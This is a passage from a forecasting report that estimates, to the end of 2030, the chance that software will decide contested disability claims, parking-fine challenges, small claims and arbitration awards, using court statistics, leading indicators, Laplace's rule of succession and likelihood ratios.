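A court that published a test like that would give forecasters an early sign that it was considering letting software decide cases. To choose other signs to watch, forecasters first have to define rapid expansion. A workable definition is that one country goes from having people decide a type of dispute to fully automating at least a tenth of those decisions within three years.

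| Setting | Rapid expansion within three years | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Agency decisions | None to a tenth of first decisions on a benefit that takes judgement, such as disability | Sweden automated 28% of parental benefit decisions in the first year, using registers |
| Traffic and parking fines | None to a tenth of drivers' challenges | None known |
| Small claims courts | None to a tenth of contested claims | None known |
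| Arbitration bodies | None to a tenth of awards in contested disputes | None known |

Routine agency decisions need a different threshold because computers already make so many of them. A gain of ten percentage points a year in the automated share would be rapid, about five times the recent pace for German income tax and nearly twice the pace for Swedish parental benefit after its first year.

For small claims, the size of the tenth depends on which claims are counted. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil courts* (2025) reports 259,950 defended claims in England and Wales in 2024, a tenth of which is about 26,000. Only 48,743 claims went to trial that year, and a tenth of those is about 4,900. Trials are the better base because most defended claims settle or lapse before a decision. Both counts include larger claims, so the figure for small claims alone would be lower, but still far above the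 100 judgments needed to resolve the small claims question "yes". That question could therefore resolve "yes" without any rapid expansion.

A three-year expansion that finishes by the end of 2030 has to start by the end of 2027, so indicator readings over the next year or so matter most.

### Are people suing more because of AI?

Vos argues that courts will have to automate because AI will bring them more claims than judges can hear. In a February 2026 speech reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims*, he said that people with a grievance now turn first to ChatGPT or Copilot, which can produce an arguable claim for free.

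The best data come from American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that people without lawyers brought 16.8% of civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases, compared with a long-term average of 11%. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found almost the same rise by comparing the years before and after ChatGPT's release. The share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release and by three points a year afterwards.

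Self-represented filings rose by 54.7%, from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, but Cohen-Sasson found that all civil filings rose by only 2.9%, partly because people with lawyers filed slightly fewer. The courts' workload still grew. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Each entry is a motion, response or order that someone has to deal with.

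Both studies also looked for AI-written text. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 1,600 complaints and found that the flagged share rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The detector wrongly flagged one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson used a different method and flagged 13.9% of freely written complaints in two categories of case. The flagged complaints cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest.

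About 35% of today's self-represented filings are above the old quarterly average. If 13.9% of all self-represented filings are AI-written, and nobody would have filed those without AI, they would account for roughly two-fifths of the increase. The real effect could be smaller, because some of those people would have sued anyway. It could also be larger, because the method misses people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves.

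Neither study claims to show that AI caused the rise, and there are other explanations. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt grew. Federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf cut back sharply in 2025. Self-represented filings also rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, before such software existed. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports a much smaller rise of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. The two counts probably cover different cases, but both suggest that more people go to court without lawyers in hard economic times.

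Economic hardship doesn't easily explain why the growth sped up after 2022, or why it is concentrated in cases that depend on a well-organised written account. AI probably explains part of the American increase, but nobody has shown how much.

American state courts hear most small disputes, and the evidence there concerns how complaints are written rather than how many are filed. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined in Santa Clara County, up from almost none in 2022. That share excludes debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). Such numbers are fragile, since one detector the Stanford team tested flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. To get a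 firmer estimate, the team calibrated its detectors on filings that almost certainly came from AI because they cited invented cases.

### England's record quarter

England and Wales had a record 571,250 county court claims between April and June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). Legal Futures' *Vos eyes machine-made decisions for property disputes* reports that Vos suggested the recent increase "may be" partly due to AI. The Ministry of Justice attributes the increase mainly to companies claiming unpaid charges for parking on private land.

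The ministry's explanation fits better. Claims for less than £500 rose by 21% in a year to 245,000. That rise of about 42,500 made up about three-quarters of the whole increase. A few companies that file in bulk can change the total substantially, and the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* had warned of this in 2025, when claims were also rising.

Defended claims, however, rose by 15% to 82,000, faster than claims as a whole, which could be because AI is helping people write defences. But more parking claims would also lead to more defences, and the Law Gazette reports that trials fell by 10% to 12,000 over the same period.

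Waiting times don't show a court system close to collapse. The median small claim took 41 weeks to reach trial, 0.7 weeks longer than a year before. In the previous quarter the median was 37.6 weeks, down more than five weeks from a year earlier, according to Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026). The courts can absorb extra claims because 94% of judgments go to claimants whose opponents never replied.

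The pressure is greater in the tribunals, which hear employment disputes and appeals against government decisions. They had 887,000 open cases at the end of June, 16% more than a year earlier and the most since 2013, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Appeals over benefits and child support rose by 55%, but the tribunal closed only 9% more. Individual employment claims rose by 28%, while the number closed fell by 6%. Judges say the evidence that AI is making these claims more complicated is anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026).

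A rise in filings can also come from a change in the rules. Since 1 January 2026, German local courts, where parties don't need lawyers, have heard claims of up to €10,000, twice the old limit. Two lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Update of German civil procedure rules could bring AI to the fore* expect more AI-assisted claims as a result. But the higher limit will probably increase local courts' filings in 2026, after decades of decline, even without AI.

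Even if AI filings swamp the courts, judges can respond by turning people away. In October 2026 Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned that courts can't give an "unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Higher fees, page limits and filing bans are cheaper than building an automated judge, and a court can introduce some of them without a new law.

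### Garfield AI wins £7,000

Garfield AI is an English law firm that offers its service through software, which helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. The Solicitors Regulation Authority approved it in 2025.

Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, used an AI-powered law firm to pursue a client over £7,000 in unpaid fees. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that the firm's software produced the letter demanding payment, the claim, the reply to the client's counterclaim, four witness statements and the bundle of papers for trial. She decided not to argue the case herself, so the firm hired a barrister she had chosen, Dominic Li. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026), which reported the win in June, dates the hearing to 14 May 2026. After three hours, a judge at Wandsworth County Court awarded her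 the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

Li said the case depended on whether there had been an oral agreement and what its terms were. Nobody has shown that a language model can settle that kind of question, and in this case a human judge settled it.

The firm's founder, Philip Young, says the case would not have existed without Garfield, because Taquidir could not afford lawyers. If so, the software added a three-hour hearing to the court's workload. But users have started only slightly more than 600 claims in a little over a year, and have recovered or resolved more than £500,000, or roughly £800 a claim. At about 150 claims a quarter, Garfield could account for at most 0.3% of the latest English increase.

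The win is weak evidence about automated adjudication, since the software worked for one side and a person decided the case. If services like this start to strain the courts, the first sign should be a rise in small claims trials. HMCTS (2026), the courts and tribunals service for England and Wales, publishes monthly figures on claims, defences, waiting times and mediations, so a forecaster can track the stages before trial with little delay.

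### Rank the indicators

An indicator is useful if it rarely appears when the forecast event is not coming. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of seeing the indicator if the event is coming by the probability of seeing it if the event is not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of courts preparing to let software decide contested claims would first sign a contract for such software, and that 2% of other courts would sign one. The contract then has a likelihood ratio of 40. Suppose also that a senior judge has given a speech about AI in 90% of the courts that are preparing and 60% of the others, which gives the speech a ratio of 1.5. Because the ratio multiplies the odds, a forecast of 3% would rise to about 55% after the contract and to about 4% after the speech.

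The table ranks eight indicators by how far they should move a forecast.

| What to watch | Where to find it | Reading in late 2026 | Threshold for changing a forecast | False alarms so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law that sends contested cases to software unless a party opts out | Parliaments' websites | None known; Estonia and Latvia cover undisputed debts | Passed, with a start date before 2029 | None, because no such law exists |
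| Contract for software that decides, not only drafts | Tender databases, council and court records | None known; Los Angeles is paying for drafting | Signed, with no person approving each decision | Unknown; Britain dropped six AI welfare prototypes |
| Statute that lets software exercise discretion | Parliaments' websites | Passed in Australia, pending in Estonia | An agency sets a date for using it | Some of Australia's 35 broad clauses may never have been used |
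| Court enforces an award no person signed | Law reports | None; a Quebec court annulled an award over AI use | An appeals court enforces one | Chinese lenders' instant awards, until courts refused them in 2018 |
| Insurers or banks put AI arbitration in standard contracts | Contract terms, arbitration bodies | None known | One clause covering 1,000 disputes a year | The AAA's insurance plan, not open by early December |
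| Appeals against automated decisions | Agency and ombudsman reports | Reviewers changed 59% of the Australian aged care decisions they ruled on | Below 10% for two years, with people told how to appeal | Many; few people appeal when they don't know they can |
| More cases per judge, with fewer judges | Courts' annual reports | Shenzhen up from 495 to 744 in a year | Up by half in two years while the number of judges falls | Shenzhen, where judges still decide |
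| Backlogs | Ministry of Justice, HMCTS | 887,000 open tribunal cases in Britain, up 16% | Four more quarters of growth and a bill that cites it | Brazil, with about 80 million cases waiting |

This ranking is a judgement, because there are too few cases to calculate likelihood ratios. A law with an opt-out or a contract for an automated system to decide cases would justify a ratio of 20 or more in the country concerned. A statute on discretion, an enforced award or a standard clause might justify a ratio between 3 and 10. Appeal rates, caseloads and backlogs each justify a ratio below 2 on their own.

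An opt-out law ranks first because doing nothing would count as consent. Its effect would depend on how hard it is to opt out. In disputes with tenants, the landlords with the weakest cases will leave the automated procedure if they only have to tick a box, but many will stay if they have to pay a fee or wait a year for a judge. A forecaster should therefore check the fee and the waiting time before applying the full ratio.

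For the fines question, contracts are the best place to look. Many towns pay a company to run their parking enforcement, and where national law allows, a town could let the company's software reject challenges without announcing it. The tender would usually describe the work months before the first rejection letter went out.

Forecasters should also check whether a statute has been funded. Australia's disability insurance law is already in force, and the next step is likely to be a budget line or a contract for the software. If neither appears by the end of 2027, the law will look more like the 2001 clause that preceded Robodebt by 14 years.

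Forecasters should treat indicators that come from the same decision as one signal. A minister who wants automated parking appeals will give a speech, publish a bill and issue a tender within a year or two, and the tender contains most of the information in the speech and the bill.

### Signals that are weaker than they look

It is easy to read too much into speeches, which become evidence only when a budget or a draft rule follows. In the February speech, Vos predicted that AI would deliver many outcomes in the justice system, but he also insisted that human judges stay "front and centre" of final decisions about people's lives. The speech is therefore consistent with either widespread automated adjudication or continued human control of those decisions. He has since told housing lawyers that many property disputes "could be amenable to machine-made decision-making", while leaving it to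 society to decide whether it wants that.

Pilots have a mixed record as leading indicators. The French camera trials led to fines because the system they tested was complete except for the fines, whereas England's online court pilots left the judges in place. A pilot in small claims should therefore count heavily only if the software's decisions would take effect once the system moved from trial to regular use. A pilot of summaries or drafting can succeed completely without changing the small claims forecast.

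Vendors and governments announce launches but rarely report when few people use the system afterward, as happened with the AI Arbitrator. A more useful indicator is the number of decisions that have taken effect without a person's approval.

Surveys of judges' use of AI have a similar problem. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that more than 60% of American federal judges have used AI at least once, but a judge who once asked a chatbot to shorten a paragraph counts the same as one who drafts every ruling with it.

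Every press report so far of robot judges deciding contested claims has been wrong, most famously in Estonia. Reporters may also miss real automation when it happens. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) observes that failures get the attention while courts' ordinary uses of AI go mostly unnoticed. A town that stopped checking its software's replies to drivers would be less newsworthy than a judge who cited an invented case, so a lack of press coverage is only modest evidence that nothing has changed.

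### Signals of a halt

A court ruling that a person must make the decision is the best early warning of a halt to automation, provided that it binds the government in every case. The Estonian Supreme Court's judgment on responsible lending did so, but the tribunal rulings against Robodebt did not. If a country's highest court requires a human decision, forecasters could reasonably cut the chance of rapid expansion in the setting the ruling covers by at least three-quarters, unless parliament can reverse the ruling with an ordinary law.

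Large refund schemes and ministerial resignations are much more visible than early signals, but they tend to come too late to serve as leading indicators. Robodebt's refunds and the Dutch government's resignation both came after the practices they concerned had ended.

There is little evidence that a minister's resignation scares other ministers into halting automation elsewhere. Dutch fraud scoring and Australian automation both continued after the scandals. After a resignation, a forecaster might lower the chance of new high-stakes schemes in that country by about a third for two years, without changing forecasts for routine decisions or for other countries.

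Investigations can give earlier notice, as the regulator's inspection did for Sweden's sick-child model, but the Ombudsman's 2017 report helped to keep Robodebt going. An investigation's value as an indicator depends on whether the investigator can compel changes and has seen the agency's own legal advice.

Australia's aged care tool is the case to watch in 2027 for a halt to automated decisions. If the lower house passes the bill to restore the assessors' override, or the government restores it after the independent review, people will again decide these cases, with the software still in place. If neither the bill nor the review changes the tool, that would be a reason to lower the forecast withdrawal rate for schemes backed by statute.

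## Work through a forecast to the end of 2030

As of early December 2026, reasonable probabilities by the end of 2030 are about 7% for automated disability decisions, 14% for automated rejections of drivers' challenges, 4% for automated judgments in contested small claims and 4% for automated arbitration awards. All four are low because each concerns a step that people still take. A reader who disagrees with an input can change it and recalculate.

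| Input | Value | Section that establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| OECD courts that issue contested small claims judgments with no person deciding | None known | Measure how far small claims courts outside China have gone |
| Laws or bills that would allow it | None known | Choose leading indicators and the signals of rapid expansion |
| Growth in the automated share of German income tax assessments | 1.9 points a year | Count the decisions agencies already automate |
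| Chance of withdrawal | 0.5% a year for routine schemes, 2% for high-stakes schemes with a statute | Estimate how often schemes are withdrawn and return |
| Chance that a law leads to large-scale use within four years | 30% if the software must be built, 70% if it already runs with human approval | Find out what the law lets a machine decide |
| Dutch and French camera systems in which people still decide challenges | 57 years of operation by 2025 | Count automated traffic and parking fines |
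| Chance that a large arbitration body drops the signature, then reports 1,000 such awards | 15%, then 25% | Check online platforms and arbitration |

### Small claims and the rule of succession

The count remains zero, though no search of the world's courts can be complete. The Nation (2026) reported in April that Estonia uses AI judges for its version of small claims court, but the Estonian justice ministry had denied that story four years earlier. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) also records the denial.

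The usual tool for an event that has never happened is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. As with the traffic fines, the rule adds one to the number of events and two to the number of trials. Here a trial is one country in one year. The OECD's 38 members over the eight years from 2019, when the Estonian headlines appeared, to 2026 make 304 trials without an event. The four years from 2027 to 2030 add 152 more trials.

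The chance of an event in the first new trial is 1/306. If nothing happens, the chance in the next trial is 1/307, and so on. To find the chance that nothing happens in any of them, multiply the chances of nothing in each:

305/306 × 306/307 × … × 456/457 = 305/457

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of at least one event is the remainder, 152/457, or about 33%.

If the count starts in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, there are only 152 past trials and the result is 152/305, or about 50%. The earlier small claims estimates of 52% and 29% were slightly too high because they kept the yearly chance constant. The full rule lowers the yearly chance after each year without an event, which gives 44% and 27%.

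Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, explain why the start date matters so much. They show that as time is divided into ever smaller trials, the probability of an event approaches t/(T + t), where T is the past period without an event and t is the period ahead. That gives 4/(8 + 4), or 33%, and 4/(4 + 4), or 50%. The formula does not depend on the number of countries.

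For Finland alone, with eight past years and four to come, the rule gives 4/13, or 31%. That is almost the same as for all 38 countries together, which should make a forecaster suspicious. The problem is that the rule assumes an untried event has a 50% chance of happening in the first trial. If 38 countries share one unknown rate, that assumption implies a 97% chance that at least one of them would have automated contested judgments in 2019.

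Countries are not independent either. Most OECD members are bound by the same European human rights convention, and governments copy each other and buy from the same suppliers, so 304 country-years provide much less information than 304 independent observations. Treating the 38 countries as ten independent groups still gives 40/121, or 33%, so the dependence hardly changes the chance of a first case. It matters more after a first case, because one country's success would make others more likely to follow.

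*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends replacing the 50% with a first-year chance taken from comparable events or common sense. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, uses a similar method to forecast advanced AI. For automated judgments, 2023 is a sensible first year, because language models that could read a defence were then widely available. Court technology spreads slowly, so a fair first-year chance for the whole OECD might be between 2% and 5%. With 2%, the calculation is:

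4/(4 + 4 + 49) = 7%

The 49 is 1/0.02 − 1, where 0.02 is the first-year chance. The ordinary rule uses a first-year chance of 50%, which makes this term 1. With a first-year chance of 5%, the term is 19 and the result is 15%. Starting in 2019 instead would lower the results to 7% for a first-year chance of 2% and 13% for 5%, so the start date no longer matters much.

### Update on the missing bill

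No OECD parliament is known to be considering a law that would let software decide contested small claims. A forecaster can account for this with Bayesian updating, multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio.

Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that a bill would already be public if such judgments were coming by 2030. The chance of seeing no bill is then one in three if they are coming and close to one if they are not, a likelihood ratio of about 1/3. A prior probability of 33% is odds of 1 to 2, and multiplying by 1/3 gives odds of 1 to 6, or about 14%.

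The ratio is a judgement, and the table shows what other values would do to each starting point.

| Likelihood ratio | Rule from 2023 | Rule from 2019 | First-year chance 5% | First-year chance 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 50% | 33% | 15% | 7% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| 1/5 | 17% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 1/10 | 9% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

Keeping Laplace's rule leads to a forecast of 14%. But its starting assumption is so implausible here that the last two columns deserve more trust. With a ratio of 1/3, they give between 2% and 5%. Applying a second ratio for the constitutional bars would count them twice, because they are one reason why no bill exists.

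The question also requires 100 judgments and an official record of them, which lowers the estimate. The 3% chance that some court has already issued that many without anyone noticing raises it. These adjustments are small and roughly cancel, which leaves about 4%.

Another method gives the same figure. If there is a 10% chance that some OECD parliament passes such a law by the end of 2028, and a 40% chance that courts then use it enough by 2030, the combined chance is 4%.

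### Agency decisions

For routine decisions, a forecaster can extend the trend and subtract withdrawals. The automated share of German income tax assessments was 16.7% in 2024. If it rises by 1.9 points a year, it will reach 28.1% in 2030. A routine scheme has about a 2% chance of withdrawal over four years, which lowers the expected share to 27.5% (28.1% × 0.98). For a scheme that accuses people of fraud, the chance of withdrawal is 11%, which would lower the same forecast by about three points.

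The disability question has no trend to extend, because no agency is known to automate these decisions. The likeliest source of a "yes" is Australia's disability insurance scheme, which got its law in August 2026. Several things have to happen, and apart from the first and the last, these probabilities are judgements:

- The agency uses software for decisions on a large scale by 2030: 30%.
- The software makes at least a tenth of first decisions for new applicants, and not only reassessments: 50%.
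- Whoever resolves the question accepts funding for support as a disability benefit: 50%.
- An official source publishes the share: 50%.
- The scheme survives long enough, at a 2% risk of withdrawal for each of two years: 96%.

The product is 3.6%. The last step matters little because one qualifying calendar year is enough, so a scheme that collapsed in 2030 after a full year of use would still resolve the question "yes". Withdrawals would matter much more in a forecast of how many schemes are running on the last day of 2030.

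For all other OECD countries together, 3% seems fair. Kela and Nav list no such decisions, and European law requires extra safeguards for health data. Combining this 3% with the earlier 3.6% gives 1 − (0.964 × 0.97), or about 7%.

The forecast would be 10% if the question's wording explicitly counted the Australian scheme, and 3% if it excluded the scheme.

### Fines

By the end of 2026, the Dutch and French systems will have operated for a combined 59 years, with no known change in who decides challenges. The rule of succession therefore gives a 4/(59 + 4 + 1), or 6%, chance of such a change in one large national system over four years. Laplace's starting assumption matters less here because the record is long.

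Other OECD countries also have large camera systems, but they share suppliers and legal traditions, and some, like France, restrict automated appeals, so each should not count as a full independent chance. Counting them as three independent chances gives 1 − 0.94³, or about 17%. The rule probably gives too high an estimate, while the arrival of software that can read a driver's letter raises the chance. With no good evidence on the size of either effect, the simplest assumption is that they cancel.

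Towns and cities are harder to forecast because nobody has collected data on how they answer drivers. I estimate a 20% chance that one of them, or its contractor, sends 1,000 automated rejections in a year.

Together these give about a 34% chance that it happens somewhere. But the question can resolve "yes" only if an official source shows it. A national agency might publish such a change 60% of the time and a town perhaps 20%. That gives 10% from national systems and 4% from towns, or about 14%. Most of the gap between 34% and 14% comes from poor public records, so a forecaster who predicted "yes" could be scored wrong even if the change happened.

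### Arbitration

The starting estimate for arbitration was 15% × 25%, or about 4%, and the newest evidence doesn't change it. Evans (2026) concludes in *The Silicon Arbiter* that American courts cannot enforce awards made without human involvement under the Federal Arbitration Act as it stands. The 15% already assumes that arbitration bodies keep a human signature because they fear losing in court, so lowering the figure again would count the same evidence twice.

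Evans also proposes changes to the law on matters such as informed consent and meaningful review by a court. If Congress took them up, the main obstacle would begin to weaken and the 15% forecast should rise. The question also covers countries outside the OECD, so an arbitration body in one of them could resolve it too.

This forecast doesn't count awards that an arbitrator signed but software effectively decided. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such awards if they contained no invented citations.

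### What other forecasters expect

No forecasting platform or expert panel appears to have asked any of these four questions. The closest published forecasts are mostly higher, and most of them cover more loosely defined outcomes.

The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2028 at least 80% of governments will use AI agents to make routine decisions. A government might count if it used a single agent in one office, so the prediction could come true even if Germany's automated tax share rose to only 28% and no disability claim was automated. Gartner also expects that by 2029, 70% of agencies will require explainable AI and human involvement for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. It describes people keeping authority over exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases, which fits low forecasts for disability claims and drivers' challenges.

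Gartner (2025) expected 60% of agencies to use AI agents for more than half of their transactions with citizens by 2029, up from under 10%. But these transactions can include changes of address, which require no adjudication. Gartner (2024) was more cautious, predicting that fewer than a quarter of government organisations would offer generative AI services to the public by 2027 because they feared failing in public. That forecast can soon be checked, which would be an easy test of the firm's record.

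The closest market is on Manifold, where people bet with play money. *Will the Brazilian judiciary introduce some kind of AI jurisdiction before 2030?* stood at 49% in October 2025. An optional scheme may count, and the cases need not be contested, but decisions that AI secretly makes for judges do not count. Even with these generous terms, 49% looks too high. University of Oxford's *Brazil*, a country profile, lists about 20 AI tools in Brazilian criminal justice and the courts, for tasks such as case management, research and decision support. If no bill is pending there either, applying the ratio of 1/3 would lower 49% to 24%.

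Another small market, *First jobs to be replaced by AI?*, gave a 32% chance in September 2025 that AI will have taken over most American judges' jobs by 2040. Spreading that chance evenly over the years from 2027 gives about 10% by the end of 2030. The market's forecast is hard to reconcile with a 4% chance of even 100 small claims judgments, unless nearly all the change comes in the 2030s. Few people had bet in this market, so it deserves little weight.

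Forecasters on another platform, Metaculus, were far more sceptical. In *What percentage of predictions about "robotic judges" in 2070 will Terence Mauri* (2021), 22 people expected about 8% of one author's predictions to come true, though this reflects their view of the author more than their view of courts.

Judges rarely put dates on their predictions. Posner and Saran quote Chief Justice John Roberts, who said in 2023 that human judges "will be around for a while". Vos's estimate of 15 to 20 years is the clearest, and it fits a low figure for 2030. European administrative judges presented a statement in Ljubljana in May 2025 that AI "should never replace human judges". This is a position rather than a forecast, but the people who hold it would have to run any new system.

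### Errors that change the number

The rule of succession is very sensitive to false positives. If a forecaster believed The Nation and counted Estonia as one event in 304 trials, the chance of another by 2030 would rise from 33% to 56%. Counting a pilot would have the same effect. The Los Angeles test of a drafting tool did happen, but it belongs to a different question.

Treating online courts as automated courts is a worse error. Counting the online courts in British Columbia, England and Germany as three instances of automated adjudication gives a forecast of 80%, although people decide the contested cases in all three.

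Mixing contested and undefended cases can settle the question before anyone forecasts it, because Latvia's law on undisputed debts would already count.

Forecasters who ignore withdrawals usually do so because they collect launches from press releases, and nobody issues one when a scheme ends or shrinks, as Estonia's payment order scheme did.

### When to revise

| Date | What to check | Revision |
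|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2026 | Australian agencies' new privacy policies | If the disability agency already uses software for funding decisions, use 70% in place of 30%; the agency forecast rises to 11% |
| January 2027 | Whether the AAA has opened its AI Arbitrator to insurance disputes | If so, raise the 25% to 40%; the platform forecast rises to 6% |
| Mid-2027 | Independent review of Australia's aged care tool | If the tool survives unchanged, halve the 2% withdrawal rate; the agency forecast barely moves |
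| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act duties begin for benefits and court systems | If a European agency has launched automated disability decisions before the deadline, double the 3% for other countries; the agency forecast rises to 9% |
| End of 2027 | A budget line or contract for Australia's disability software | If there is neither, cut the 30% to 10%; the agency forecast falls to 4% |
| During 2028 | First evaluation of Germany's online civil procedure | Change the small claims forecast only if the ministry proposes decisions without a judge |
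| End of 2028 | Any OECD law on automated judgments in contested small claims | If one has passed, use 30%, or 70% if its courts already use the software for drafts; if none has, go below 1% |
| 30 June 2031 | Official reports, statistics and audits | Resolve all four questions |

Between those dates, the forecasts should fall simply because less time remains. In the small claims calculation, each year without an event moves one year from the future to the past, so the denominator stays at 57 while the numerator falls from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. A forecast of 4% today therefore becomes about 3% at the end of 2027 and 2% a year later. A forecaster who still says 4% at the end of 2029 is in effect claiming that the chance per year has quadrupled, and should be able to point to a bill or contract that justifies the increase.
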